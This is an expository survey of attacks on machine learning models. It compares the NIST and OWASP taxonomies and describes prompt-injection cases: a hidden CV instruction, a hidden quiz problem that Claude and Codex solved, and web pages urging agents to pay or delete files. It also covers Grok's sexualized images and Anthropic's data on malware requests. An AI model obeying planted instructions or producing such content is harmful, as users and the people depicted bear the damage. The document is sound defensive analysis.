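# What attackers try to make machine learning models output: malicious content, payloads, false intermediate results and leaked data

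## What models output and who tries to corrupt it

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by its developers. They adjust its parameters, often billions of numbers, until it does well on a large collection of examples. Attackers usually want a particular output from the model, and what they can get depends on the kind of model and on where its output goes next.

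A classifier outputs a label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". A detector also outputs locations. It might turn a street photograph into a set of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A language model outputs text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The program computes which tokens are likely to follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Computer code, database queries and web pages are also text, so a language model can produce them too.

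In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) put classifiers and detectors under "predictive AI" and models that produce text or images under "generative AI". In March 2025 they still counted most industrial uses as predictive. An attacker can only make a spam filter choose the wrong one of two labels, but can try to make a language model write any kind of wrong or harmful text.

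### Where the output goes

A person may read a model's output, a program may run or display it, or another model may take it as input. It may also reach someone who should never have seen it. A different kind of output is unwanted in each case.

Malicious content does harm through the person who reads or views it. That person may have asked for it, knowing that the model was supposed to refuse, or may take it for honest advice, as when a shopper asks a chatbot where to buy shoes and gets the address of a fake store. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots such questions, covering about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9%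 warned the shopper away.

A payload is output that does harm when another program runs, displays, installs or follows it. For example, an assistant asked to free up disk space on a home computer might output a command that deletes every file. The command does no damage until the computer runs it, but many applications use a model's output immediately. Vassilev and colleagues note that software may use the output to fill in part of a web page, or to build a command that executes without human supervision.

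False intermediate results are harder to notice because no person reads them. They occur in pipelines, where each step uses the output of an earlier one. In a car with driving software, for example, one model labels road signs and later steps set the speed. Researchers have altered the image of a stop sign so that a model labeled it as a speed limit sign. If this happened in the car, the later steps would use the wrong label, and the passengers would see only that the car failed to stop.

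Leaked data may be accurate, but it reaches someone who shouldn't have it, as when a shop's help chatbot shows one customer another customer's address. The information can come from the model's training data, traces of which remain in its parameters, or from material that the application gives the model when it is used. Getting at this material can take very little skill. Vassilev and colleagues describe applications that give the model database rows to summarize in general terms, where a user can get the rows themselves by asking for them.

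### One channel for instructions and data

A language model's context is everything it reads to produce one answer: the developer's instructions, the user's request, retrieved documents, results from tools such as web search, and sometimes notes from earlier conversations. The model receives all of these as one sequence, even though the developer sees them as different things.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the usual way of giving a model outside data as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data, and ‖ joins the two strings. In the paper's example, p tells the model to act as an expert software engineer, inspect a bug report and fix the problems in it, and d is the report. Anyone who can file a bug report can therefore write part of the model's input. If the report contains its own task, the model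 may carry out that task as well as the developer's, or instead of it.

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's context that the model follows as an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page rather than from the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs against the job requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter regards the CV as data, but the model computes the next token from all the text so far, with no separate category for data.

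In a harmless experiment described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two current AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz with five visible questions and asked for worked answers. One version of the file also contained a sixth problem, invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from it. Both assistants solved all six problems correctly, so the hidden text changed the assignment without causing any mathematical errors. By Howard's account, they recognized that something about the document was peculiar but did the extra problem anyway.

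Mixing data with commands made computers vulnerable long before language models existed. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces many familiar computer vulnerabilities to it, including SQL injection in databases. Developers of language model applications try to separate the two with labels and delimiters that mark which text is data and which is commands. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary, because the labels are also text in the same context.

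Before a language model computes anything, it converts each token into a list of numbers, and it does this the same way for instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such a design cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless something in the architecture enforces a separation. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) tried to add one to two small models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters. One variant of each model received the system prompt, the user's input and the model's own response in separate streams, while another was trained on the same data merged into one stream. The variants with separate streams resisted injection better without any security training. This is encouraging, but better resistance in two small models is far from perfect prevention. For products already in use, Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s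 continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem cannot be solved once and then left alone.

Injection matters most for agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model requests a tool, software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model uses that context to produce its next step. A web page that an agent opens early in a task stays in the context for later steps, some of which may send messages or spend money. The user may have typed only one harmless sentence at the start, or nothing at all if the agent sorts incoming mail on its own.

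### Who the attackers are

Attackers differ in which part of a system they can touch, and this largely settles who gets hurt.

To attack a model, a user only needs to be able to send it requests. When a user gets forbidden content out of a model, the victims are other people, such as the person shown in a faked image. In other cases the operator, the business that runs the service, bears the loss. For example, Schneier mentions someone who tricked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for one dollar.

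A third party has no access to the conversation but controls something the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The victim is usually the user, who asked an honest question and received an output that somebody else shaped. The third party does not always need to inject an instruction, since a plausible falsehood can be enough if the model repeats it. Landymore recounts how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot dog eating champion, a lie he had made up to prove a point.

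In April 2026 Google published a search for planted instructions across Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages but leaves out most social media. Simple phrase matching mostly turned up research papers and security articles about prompt injection, so Google's model Gemini sorted the matches by intent and people reviewed the results. Many of the remaining injections were pranks that change an assistant's tone, requests to add context to a summary, promotions for the site owner's business, or attempts to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and some would have deleted all the files on a user's machine if an assistant had carried them out. Google judged the malicious injections crude, but found 32% more of them in February 2026 than in November 2025.

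Reports from later in the year describe more purposeful attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). In October, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails written for both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

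An attacker who contributes training data acts earlier, before the model is finished. Developers of large models collect text and images from many websites, and some datasets are just lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A model trained on that content might misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, or suggest insecure code to programmers. This harms people who use the model long afterwards and never saw the attacker's page.

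The supplier of a model has the most control. Many companies build products on models they did not train, and a malicious supplier can offer one with a hidden behaviour in its parameters. Researchers have found that such behaviour can survive further training by the company that adopts the model, including safety training. Both that company and its customers are then victims.

One person can hold two of these positions. For example, the owner of a web page is a third party when an assistant opens the page, and becomes a contributor to training data if a developer later copies it into a dataset.

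### Attack or accident

Models also produce bad output when nobody has interfered with them. Vassilev and colleagues define an attack as deliberate interference and don't cover plain inaccuracy. The output alone often doesn't show whether an attack or an ordinary error caused it.

Chatbots have given out wrong telephone numbers without anyone planning it. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that in June 2025 a WhatsApp user asked Meta's AI assistant for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's number. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a man who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, because Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake.

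Criminals want the same kind of answer. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeatedly displayed fraudulent customer support numbers, and people who called them reported losing money, according to the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025). Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) described chatbots and search engines sending consumers to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks. In a survey that the British telecoms company Virgin Media O2 published in April 2026, 13% of respondents said that a search engine or AI tool had shown them a fake customer service number. That figure is only a rough guide to how common the fraud is, because it depends on people recognizing a fake, and it doesn't separate AI tools from search engines.

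The accidental number and the planted one look alike to someone seeking help, since both are ten or eleven digits under a company's name, but they harm different people. The accident exposes a stranger's private number and wastes the caller's time, so it belongs with leaked data. The planted number is malicious content, and the caller may lose savings.

The cause of wrong outputs also affects what a developer can learn from a test. A developer can estimate ordinary error by asking a model a thousand typical questions and counting the wrong answers. But an attacker can search for one input that reliably produces the wrong output and use it repeatedly, so a low error rate on typical questions is weak evidence of safety against attack. The Podqi shopping figures are hard to classify as either ordinary error or attack. Fraudsters certainly created the fake stores, but a count of risky links cannot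 show whether they set out to influence the chatbots or were targeting only human shoppers.

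## How attackers' goals are classified

Researchers began to classify attacks on machine learning in the 2000s, when much of their work concerned spam filters. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to an email could get it past a simple filter while leaving the message readable. Spammers misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words common in ordinary mail. In 2005 they began putting the message in an attached image, where a filter that checked only text would miss it.

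### Three properties of a goal

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's goal by three properties, one of which is the security violation. It can take three forms. In an integrity violation, the attacker gets something past the system without disrupting its normal operation, such as a spam email that reaches an inbox. In an availability violation, the attacker stops legitimate users from using the system normally, for example by adding so many misleading examples to a spam filter's training data that it blocks ordinary mail. In a privacy violation, the attacker infers private information about the system, its users or its data from the model's behavior.

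Attack specificity describes which inputs the attacker cares about. A targeted attack concerns a particular set, such as emails to one company, while an indiscriminate attack concerns any input.

Error specificity describes whether the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. Suppose f is a classifier, x′ is an input the attacker has altered, and y is the correct label for x′. In an error-generic attack, any wrong label will do, so the attacker only needs f(x′) ≠ y. In an error-specific attack, the attacker needs f(x′) = t for a chosen wrong label t. Someone who wants a car to drive through a stop sign may accept any label other than "stop", but someone who wants the car to speed up needs "speed limit". For a spam filter, the two conditions are the same because each message has only one possible wrong label.

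The word "targeted" causes confusion because some researchers use it for attacks that aim at a specific wrong label, whereas Biggio and Roli reserve it for attacks on specific inputs. An attack that makes every stop sign look like a speed limit sign is therefore targeted in the first sense but may be indiscriminate in Biggio and Roli's.

These classifications work well for models that choose from a fixed list of labels. They work less well for language models, because they define an error relative to a correct label y, and a request for a poem or a computer program has many acceptable answers. Sometimes the attacker also wants correct output, such as working malware from a model whose developer trained it to refuse such requests.

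### The four objectives in NIST's taxonomy

Vassilev and colleagues keep integrity, availability and privacy in their NIST taxonomy of March 2025, but define them somewhat differently. They define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants. This is broader than getting something past a detector, so it easily covers the altered stop sign, where the attacker may not be trying to evade detection.

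A privacy compromise is the unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information, such as training data or the model's own parameters or design. Security specialists would usually call the theft of a model's parameters a breach of confidentiality, but Vassilev and colleagues follow the custom in machine learning research of using "privacy" for leaks of both data and models.

Availability attacks disrupt other people's timely and reliable access to a system. Some need no special access. In an energy-latency attack, for example, the attacker only has to send inputs that make the model do an unusually large amount of computation.

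The taxonomy has a fourth objective for generative models, misuse. Vassilev and colleagues explain that attackers gained a new target when developers began adding technical protections against harmful uses of their models. A misuse violation is an attempt to get around these protections. Predictive models seldom need this category because models such as spam filters have few abilities that criminals could use.

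The older categories fit this case badly. A person who gets malware out of a chatbot has not interrupted anyone's service or learned anything private. In most integrity violations, somebody corrupts an answer that the user or operator relies on, but here the user gets the answer they asked for and the victims are other people. It could still be called an integrity violation, because the developer intended the model to refuse. The taxonomy's index reflects this difference by listing indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy but not under misuse, where the only entry is prompt injection in general.

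Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life when the attack takes place, and the attacker's abilities and knowledge. These categories separate attackers who share a goal but pose different problems for a defender. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and may only be able to send it requests. White-box attacks require strong assumptions, but researchers study them to test how a system holds up in the worst case.

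### OWASP's ranked list

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of risks for software developers. On August 3, 2026, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers software built on large language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a software security company, gives the new order along with each entry's place in the 2025 edition:

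1. Prompt injection (previously first).
2. Sensitive information disclosure (second).
3. Excessive agency (sixth): the model has more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires.
4. Supply chain (third): a model, dataset or piece of software from an outside supplier has a flaw.
5. Data and model poisoning (fourth): someone tampers with the training data or the model.
6. Unbounded consumption (tenth): requests can use up computing power or money without limit.
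7. Misinformation (ninth): the model gives a false or misleading answer that looks credible.
8. Hidden context exposure (seventh, as "system prompt leakage"): a user can extract instructions or other material that the developer meant to keep out of sight.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (eighth): the databases that applications search to find documents for the model have flaws.
10. Improper output handling (fifth): software uses the model's output without checking it first.

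Earlier editions ranked entries by practitioners' votes alone. This time the project also gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, as its co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, another security company. Of these, 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders wanted the data to be able to move an entry when it differed widely from the vote, but they did not want a single noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

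Misinformation showed the widest gap, ranking near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incident data, so it rose two places. Invicti attributes the gap to practitioners still picturing a person reading a wrong answer in a chat window, when many applications now act on the answer. Its example is a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical vulnerability, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for.

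That example doesn't involve an attacker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP attributes misinformation to causes including invented facts, ambiguous prompts and biased data. The high count is therefore weak evidence that attackers are deliberately causing false answers, though it is good evidence that false answers cause problems.

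Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the practitioner vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP probably combined scores rather than ranks, and prompt injection was probably far ahead in the vote. If OWASP had averaged ranks, weighting the vote at 75% and the data at 25%, an entry that came first in the vote and eleventh in the data would average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. It would lose to an entry that came second in both, which would average 2.

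In a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP argues that the count is low because teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely used injection, or if the people who reported a data leak did not know that an injection had caused it.

The vote and the data agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. But Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubted excessive agency should rank so high. He argued that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it could make an organization less secure. This argument would be more convincing for a system that can reliably notice its faults than for one that has just followed an attacker's instruction.

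Improper output handling fell five places, further than any other entry, even though OWASP broadened it. According to Invicti, the entry now covers terminals that act on control codes in a model's output and programs that automatically fetch links in that output, which can leak data. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the risks above it had become more urgent, and that output handling was still not safe.

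The fall may also be partly due to how developers build applications. If a program blindly runs a command that a model wrote, the fault is improper output handling. If the developer gives the same model a tool for deleting files that it never needed, the fault is excessive agency. As more applications use agents, some of the same harm may move from one entry to the other. OWASP has had a separate top ten for agents since December 2025, and the 2026 edition refers readers to it for cases where the model acts on its own.

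### How the four kinds of output fit

None of these schemes starts from the output an attacker wants. OWASP has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including two NIST documents, but Invicti's list of the nine does not include the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The matches in this table therefore involve some judgment.

| Output | Biggio and Roli | Vassilev and colleagues | OWASP |
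|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | No clear place; integrity is closest | Misuse if the user seeks it; integrity if a third party plants it | Prompt injection; misinformation if the content is false |
| Payload | No clear place | Usually integrity; misuse if the user seeks harmful code | Improper output handling; excessive agency if the model acts through tools |
| False intermediate result | Integrity | Integrity | Misinformation, for language models only |
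| Leaked data | Privacy | Privacy | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure |

The table has no row for attacks on availability because an attacker who wants to make a service slow, expensive or useless does not need any particular output from it.

MITRE ATLAS, one of the nine frameworks, is the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It includes case studies and is organized by tactics and techniques, which describe the steps an attacker takes. The table has no column for ATLAS because the same step can lead to quite different outputs. The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026) gives each incident separate labels for ATLAS techniques and OWASP risks, and allows several of each.

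Leaked data fits best because all three schemes have a category for it, but the boundaries of those categories differ. For example, a competitor might send a model a very large number of requests and use the answers to build a copy. Vassilev and colleagues class this as a privacy attack because information about the model gets out. OWASP's list puts it under unbounded consumption, according to Infosecurity Magazine, because the application failed to limit the requests. Counts of "privacy" incidents from the two schemes would therefore cover different things.

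Payloads are the kind of output that fits NIST's taxonomy worst. If a web page contains a hidden instruction, and an assistant that reads the page outputs a command to delete the user's files, the taxonomy classifies the attack as an integrity violation by indirect prompt injection. A web page that only makes the assistant add a silly remark to a summary gets the same classification. Vassilev and colleagues have a reason to treat the two alike, since the attacker did the same thing to the model in both. They also leave conventional attacks on the platforms around a model to existing cybersecurity classifications.

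But the difference matters a great deal to defenders, because a developer can prevent the deletion by removing the assistant's permission to delete files, without making the model any harder to fool. Two entries in OWASP's list, improper output handling and excessive agency, cover this kind of repair because they concern the software around the model. More generally, OWASP advises designing that software so that nothing important breaks when someone does fool the model.

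False intermediate results fall under integrity violations, a very broad category. If a model labels an altered stop sign "speed limit", that is an integrity violation whether the label appears on a researcher's screen or sets the speed of a car. The danger depends on what the next step does with the label, but neither Biggio and Roli nor Vassilev and colleagues make this part of the attacker's goal. OWASP's misinformation entry comes closer because it explicitly includes false answers that influence an automated workflow or an agent's action. However, it also includes false answers that mislead a person, and it does not separate planted errors from accidental ones.

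### Causes and consequences

Attackers can use the same technique for different goals. In NIST's index for generative models, prompt injection appears under all four objectives. Data poisoning appears under availability and integrity, and backdoor poisoning, which plants a hidden behaviour in a model, appears under integrity and privacy. An investigator who finds a planted instruction in a document knows the attacker's method, but still has to work out whether they wanted to steal data, change an answer or stop the assistant from working. The index also has a fifth heading, supply chain attacks, which is a route of attack rather than a goal.

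OWASP's list mixes causes and consequences more freely. Prompt injection and poisoning are ways of interfering with a model. Misinformation and sensitive information disclosure are possible results, and excessive agency is a design fault that makes the consequences worse. The list has no entry for lost files. The case of the assistant that deleted the user's files could come under prompt injection because of the web page, under excessive agency because the assistant did not need the power to delete, or under improper output handling because the software ran the command unchecked.

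This is reasonable in a checklist, since a developer can work on each fault separately. It is awkward in a ranking based on incident data, because an entry's count depends on which part of each incident report the classifier uses. A report that an assistant revealed customer records may well describe the records in detail and barely mention the email whose injected instructions caused the leak. If many reports are like this, disclosure will look common in the data and prompt injection will look rare, even where the injection caused the disclosure.

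OWASP ranks what can go wrong with an application, whether or not an attacker causes it, while Vassilev and colleagues cover only deliberate attacks. OWASP's definition of prompt injection, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. Its account of sensitive information disclosure includes cases where people accidentally enter confidential data that the application later shows to someone else.

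### What incident counts leave out

An incident can only enter a database if somebody notices it and makes it public, which favours some kinds of output over others. When a chatbot writes something outrageous, the user can post a screenshot. A false intermediate result may go unnoticed, and a company that discovers a leak may prefer to fix it quietly. A low count can therefore mean that an attack is rare, that defenders usually stop it, or that victims seldom recognize it.

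A vulnerability record also shows only that a flaw existed, not that anyone exploited it. OWASP's 7,714 records come from vulnerability databases as well as a database of harms, so the total is not a count of attacks or victims.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a separate collection from OWASP's, uses the word "incident" broadly. It includes real breaches, published vulnerabilities, attacks that researchers have demonstrated, and findings from security tests. It also has an entry for each probe in garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. The total therefore counts a test probe the same as an actual theft. The compilers record whether each entry comes from the real world, from research or from a vulnerability report, so readers can count the real cases separately.

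Several outlets and databases may describe the same event, so the compilers merge entries that share a vulnerability number, a source or a web link, or that have similar titles and dates within a year of each other. The merged entry keeps the highest severity rating among the originals. These rules are sensible, but a stricter or looser test for similar titles would change the total number of entries, and keeping the highest rating raises the severity figures.

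OWASP sorted its records with automatic classifiers, and the incident tracker described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to sort reports along five taxonomies. The MIT team recognized that these models might not classify reports as consistently as experts do, and compared eight of them with two expert reviewers in a pilot study. Classification errors matter most for similar categories, such as improper output handling and excessive agency, where a short report may not contain enough information for even an expert to choose between them.

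Even if every incident were classified correctly, the counts would not give the probability that a particular application will be attacked. Estimating that also requires knowing how many applications were exposed and for how long. Almost any application with a language model can give a false answer, but only applications with tools can misuse them. Misinformation could therefore cause more incidents than excessive agency across the industry and still be the smaller danger for a company whose agent can move money.

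## Forbidden content requested by users: Grok's images and malware writing

The simplest way to get harmful output from a model is to ask for it. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the chatbot Grok did this publicly and on a very large scale.

### How many images Grok made

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. It has an account on Musk's social network X, where users can ask it to alter a picture and it posts the result publicly. The editing feature dates from December 29, according to The Independent. Users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask for a sexualized version without that person's consent.

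Use of Grok to make images rose steeply after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between that day and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

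Researchers estimated how many of these images were sexualized by using AI models to classify samples. The non-profit AI Forensics (2026) published the first figures on January 5, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published theirs on January 22.

| Researchers | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
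|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, posted January 1–7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million, starting December 29 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |

The results differ partly because the groups counted different things. Conger and colleagues used one model to find images containing women and another to classify images as sexual or not. They then checked a selection by hand and called their estimate conservative. CCDH used a broader definition, which included people in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear.

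CCDH extrapolated its total from a sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualized, or about 65%, and 65% of 4.6 million is about 3 million. The sample was large enough to make random error small. The standard error of the share is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.0034, which gives a 95% margin of about 30,000 images either way.

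The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. Each of these represents about 231 images in the full set, which gives CCDH's figure of roughly 23,000. Even if the researchers classified every image correctly, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error.

How CCDH defined and classified sexualized images probably affects the estimate more than chance does. A picture of an invented person on a beach could count as sexualized under CCDH's definition, and so could Musk's picture of himself. CCDH did not examine users' requests or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Three million is therefore too high as a count of non-consensual images of real people, though nobody knows by how much. CCDH also looked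 only at public posts on X, and Grok has an app and a website, so the figure understates how many sexualized images Grok made in total.

Later accounts sometimes drop these qualifications. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). CCDH's figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and it covers sexualized images of children, a category that may not match every country's legal definition of CSAM. The British regulator Ofcom more carefully described content that "may amount to" CSAM or intimate image abuse.

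### What xAI and the authorities did

On January 8, X began letting only paying users create images through Grok's account, and the number of images fell significantly. On January 14, xAI restricted image editing for all users. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's X account would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, regardless of the user's country. The company also promised to stop Grok from generating such pictures from scratch, but only in places where they are illegal.

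These restrictions had gaps. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's X account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the app and website still made sexual content in private. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) cited Wired's finding that dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official were still on Grok's website.

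Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. In Britain, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation on January 12 into whether X, the network that spread the images, had met its duties under the Online Safety Act, and kept it open after xAI's changes. On February 3 Ofcom decided that xAI, which built the model, was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation.

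Ofcom then planned to test X and Grok in February and March through accounts its researchers controlled. By October it was deciding whether X had broken the law. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom also narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints, after X fixed a fault that had let users see pornography without verifying their age.

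The European Commission has not yet decided its own case. Large platforms in the EU must assess the risks their services create, and X has published three annual risk reports. Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of them, and that it rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item" in one. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

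Litigants disagree about who is responsible for the images Grok generates. In July, xAI sued a South Carolina man, accusing him of using Grok to generate CSAM, in its first such case against a user, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Later that month, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

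On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users. As evidence, it cites Grok's published instructions, which included "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. It also accuses X of misleading the public in January about how well the new restrictions worked.

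The company replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), it also said that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and that people who try to create such material should be prosecuted. The courts have not yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

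### Whether misuse needs a restriction to defeat

NIST's definition of misuse requires an attempt to get around technical protections. A user who asked Grok's account for a sexualized picture of a stranger on January 2, and got it immediately, may not have got around any. The user may have broken X's terms of service, but those are written rules and do not stop a model from answering.

NIST's definition of misuse covers a user who bypassed the new restrictions on X after January 14, but perhaps not someone who made the same picture in the app, where those restrictions did not apply. The distinction would matter little to the person in the picture.

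Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 fits the definition much better. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft alleged that the group used stolen customer logins to access paid AI services, deliberately bypassed their restrictions, and sold the access. Some buyers then made sexual images of celebrities. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

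Some of Storm-2139's output resembled what Grok's users got, but Storm-2139 had to steal access and build tools, while Grok's users only had to type a sentence. The theft also gave Microsoft a claim for computer intrusion, which is harder to make against someone who used their own account and a feature the provider offered.

NIST's definition is still useful to developers for distinguishing between safeguards that need repair because someone defeated them and safeguards that have yet to be built. But it works badly for comparing products. A model with no restrictions would have no misuse violations, because its users would have nothing to defeat. If its developer added a weak filter, violations would start to accumulate.

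It would be better to define misuse by the harm the user seeks, and to record separately whether the user defeated a restriction. That would also make it easier to divide responsibility in the Grok case, where users chose the victims and the company decided what its model would do on request. But someone would then have to decide which requests are harmful. This is fairly easy for sexualized images of children, but harder for code, since security testers write many of the same programs as criminals.

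### Malware requests in Anthropic's records

Outsiders could count Grok's images because the chatbot posted them publicly. Requests for malware are usually private, so the best evidence about them comes from the companies that run the models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

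These were some of the accounts Anthropic banned for such activity. Guru and colleagues chose them because the company had enough detail about what the users did. They summarized the activity on each account and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of methods attackers use against computer systems. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
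|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling or getting past security tools | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of the accounts therefore used Claude to prepare tools, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network. Between the first and second halves of the year, observations of developing tools and other capabilities fell by 12%, while observations of searching a system for user accounts, which usually happens after a break-in, rose by 8.9%.

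Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 reflect how much the model could help, and up to 30 reflect actual or possible consequences. Because the points are added, an account can score highly even if one part is zero. For example, someone who built working malware would get a substantial score even with no evidence that they had used it. Guru and colleagues note that the scores therefore do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

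The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also conclude that more attackers are using AI, but a rising share within a selected group cannot establish this.

The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues treat this use as the strongest marker of a dangerous user. Some of the difference may arise because the scoring gives such activities a high weight.

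A list of the techniques an attacker used can mislead about the risk they pose. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an attacker connected its coding agent, Claude Code, to hacking tools. The agent ran commands, explored networks and chose many of the next steps itself, although a person directed the final download of data. The attacker received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts. ATT&CK has no category for an agent that links the stages of an attack on its own.

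### What a provider can see

A provider can see requests that no outside researcher could collect, along with the model's answers and the order of the exchanges. It can also see when a user moves from writing a program to running commands on somebody else's network, at least if the model runs those commands.

Anthropic sees much less of what happens afterwards. A user can copy malware out of a conversation and never mention it again, so Anthropic cannot tell from its records how many of the 560 accounts that developed malware went on to infect anyone. Similarly, the figure for work inside networks may be low because attackers do that work by hand or with another company's model.

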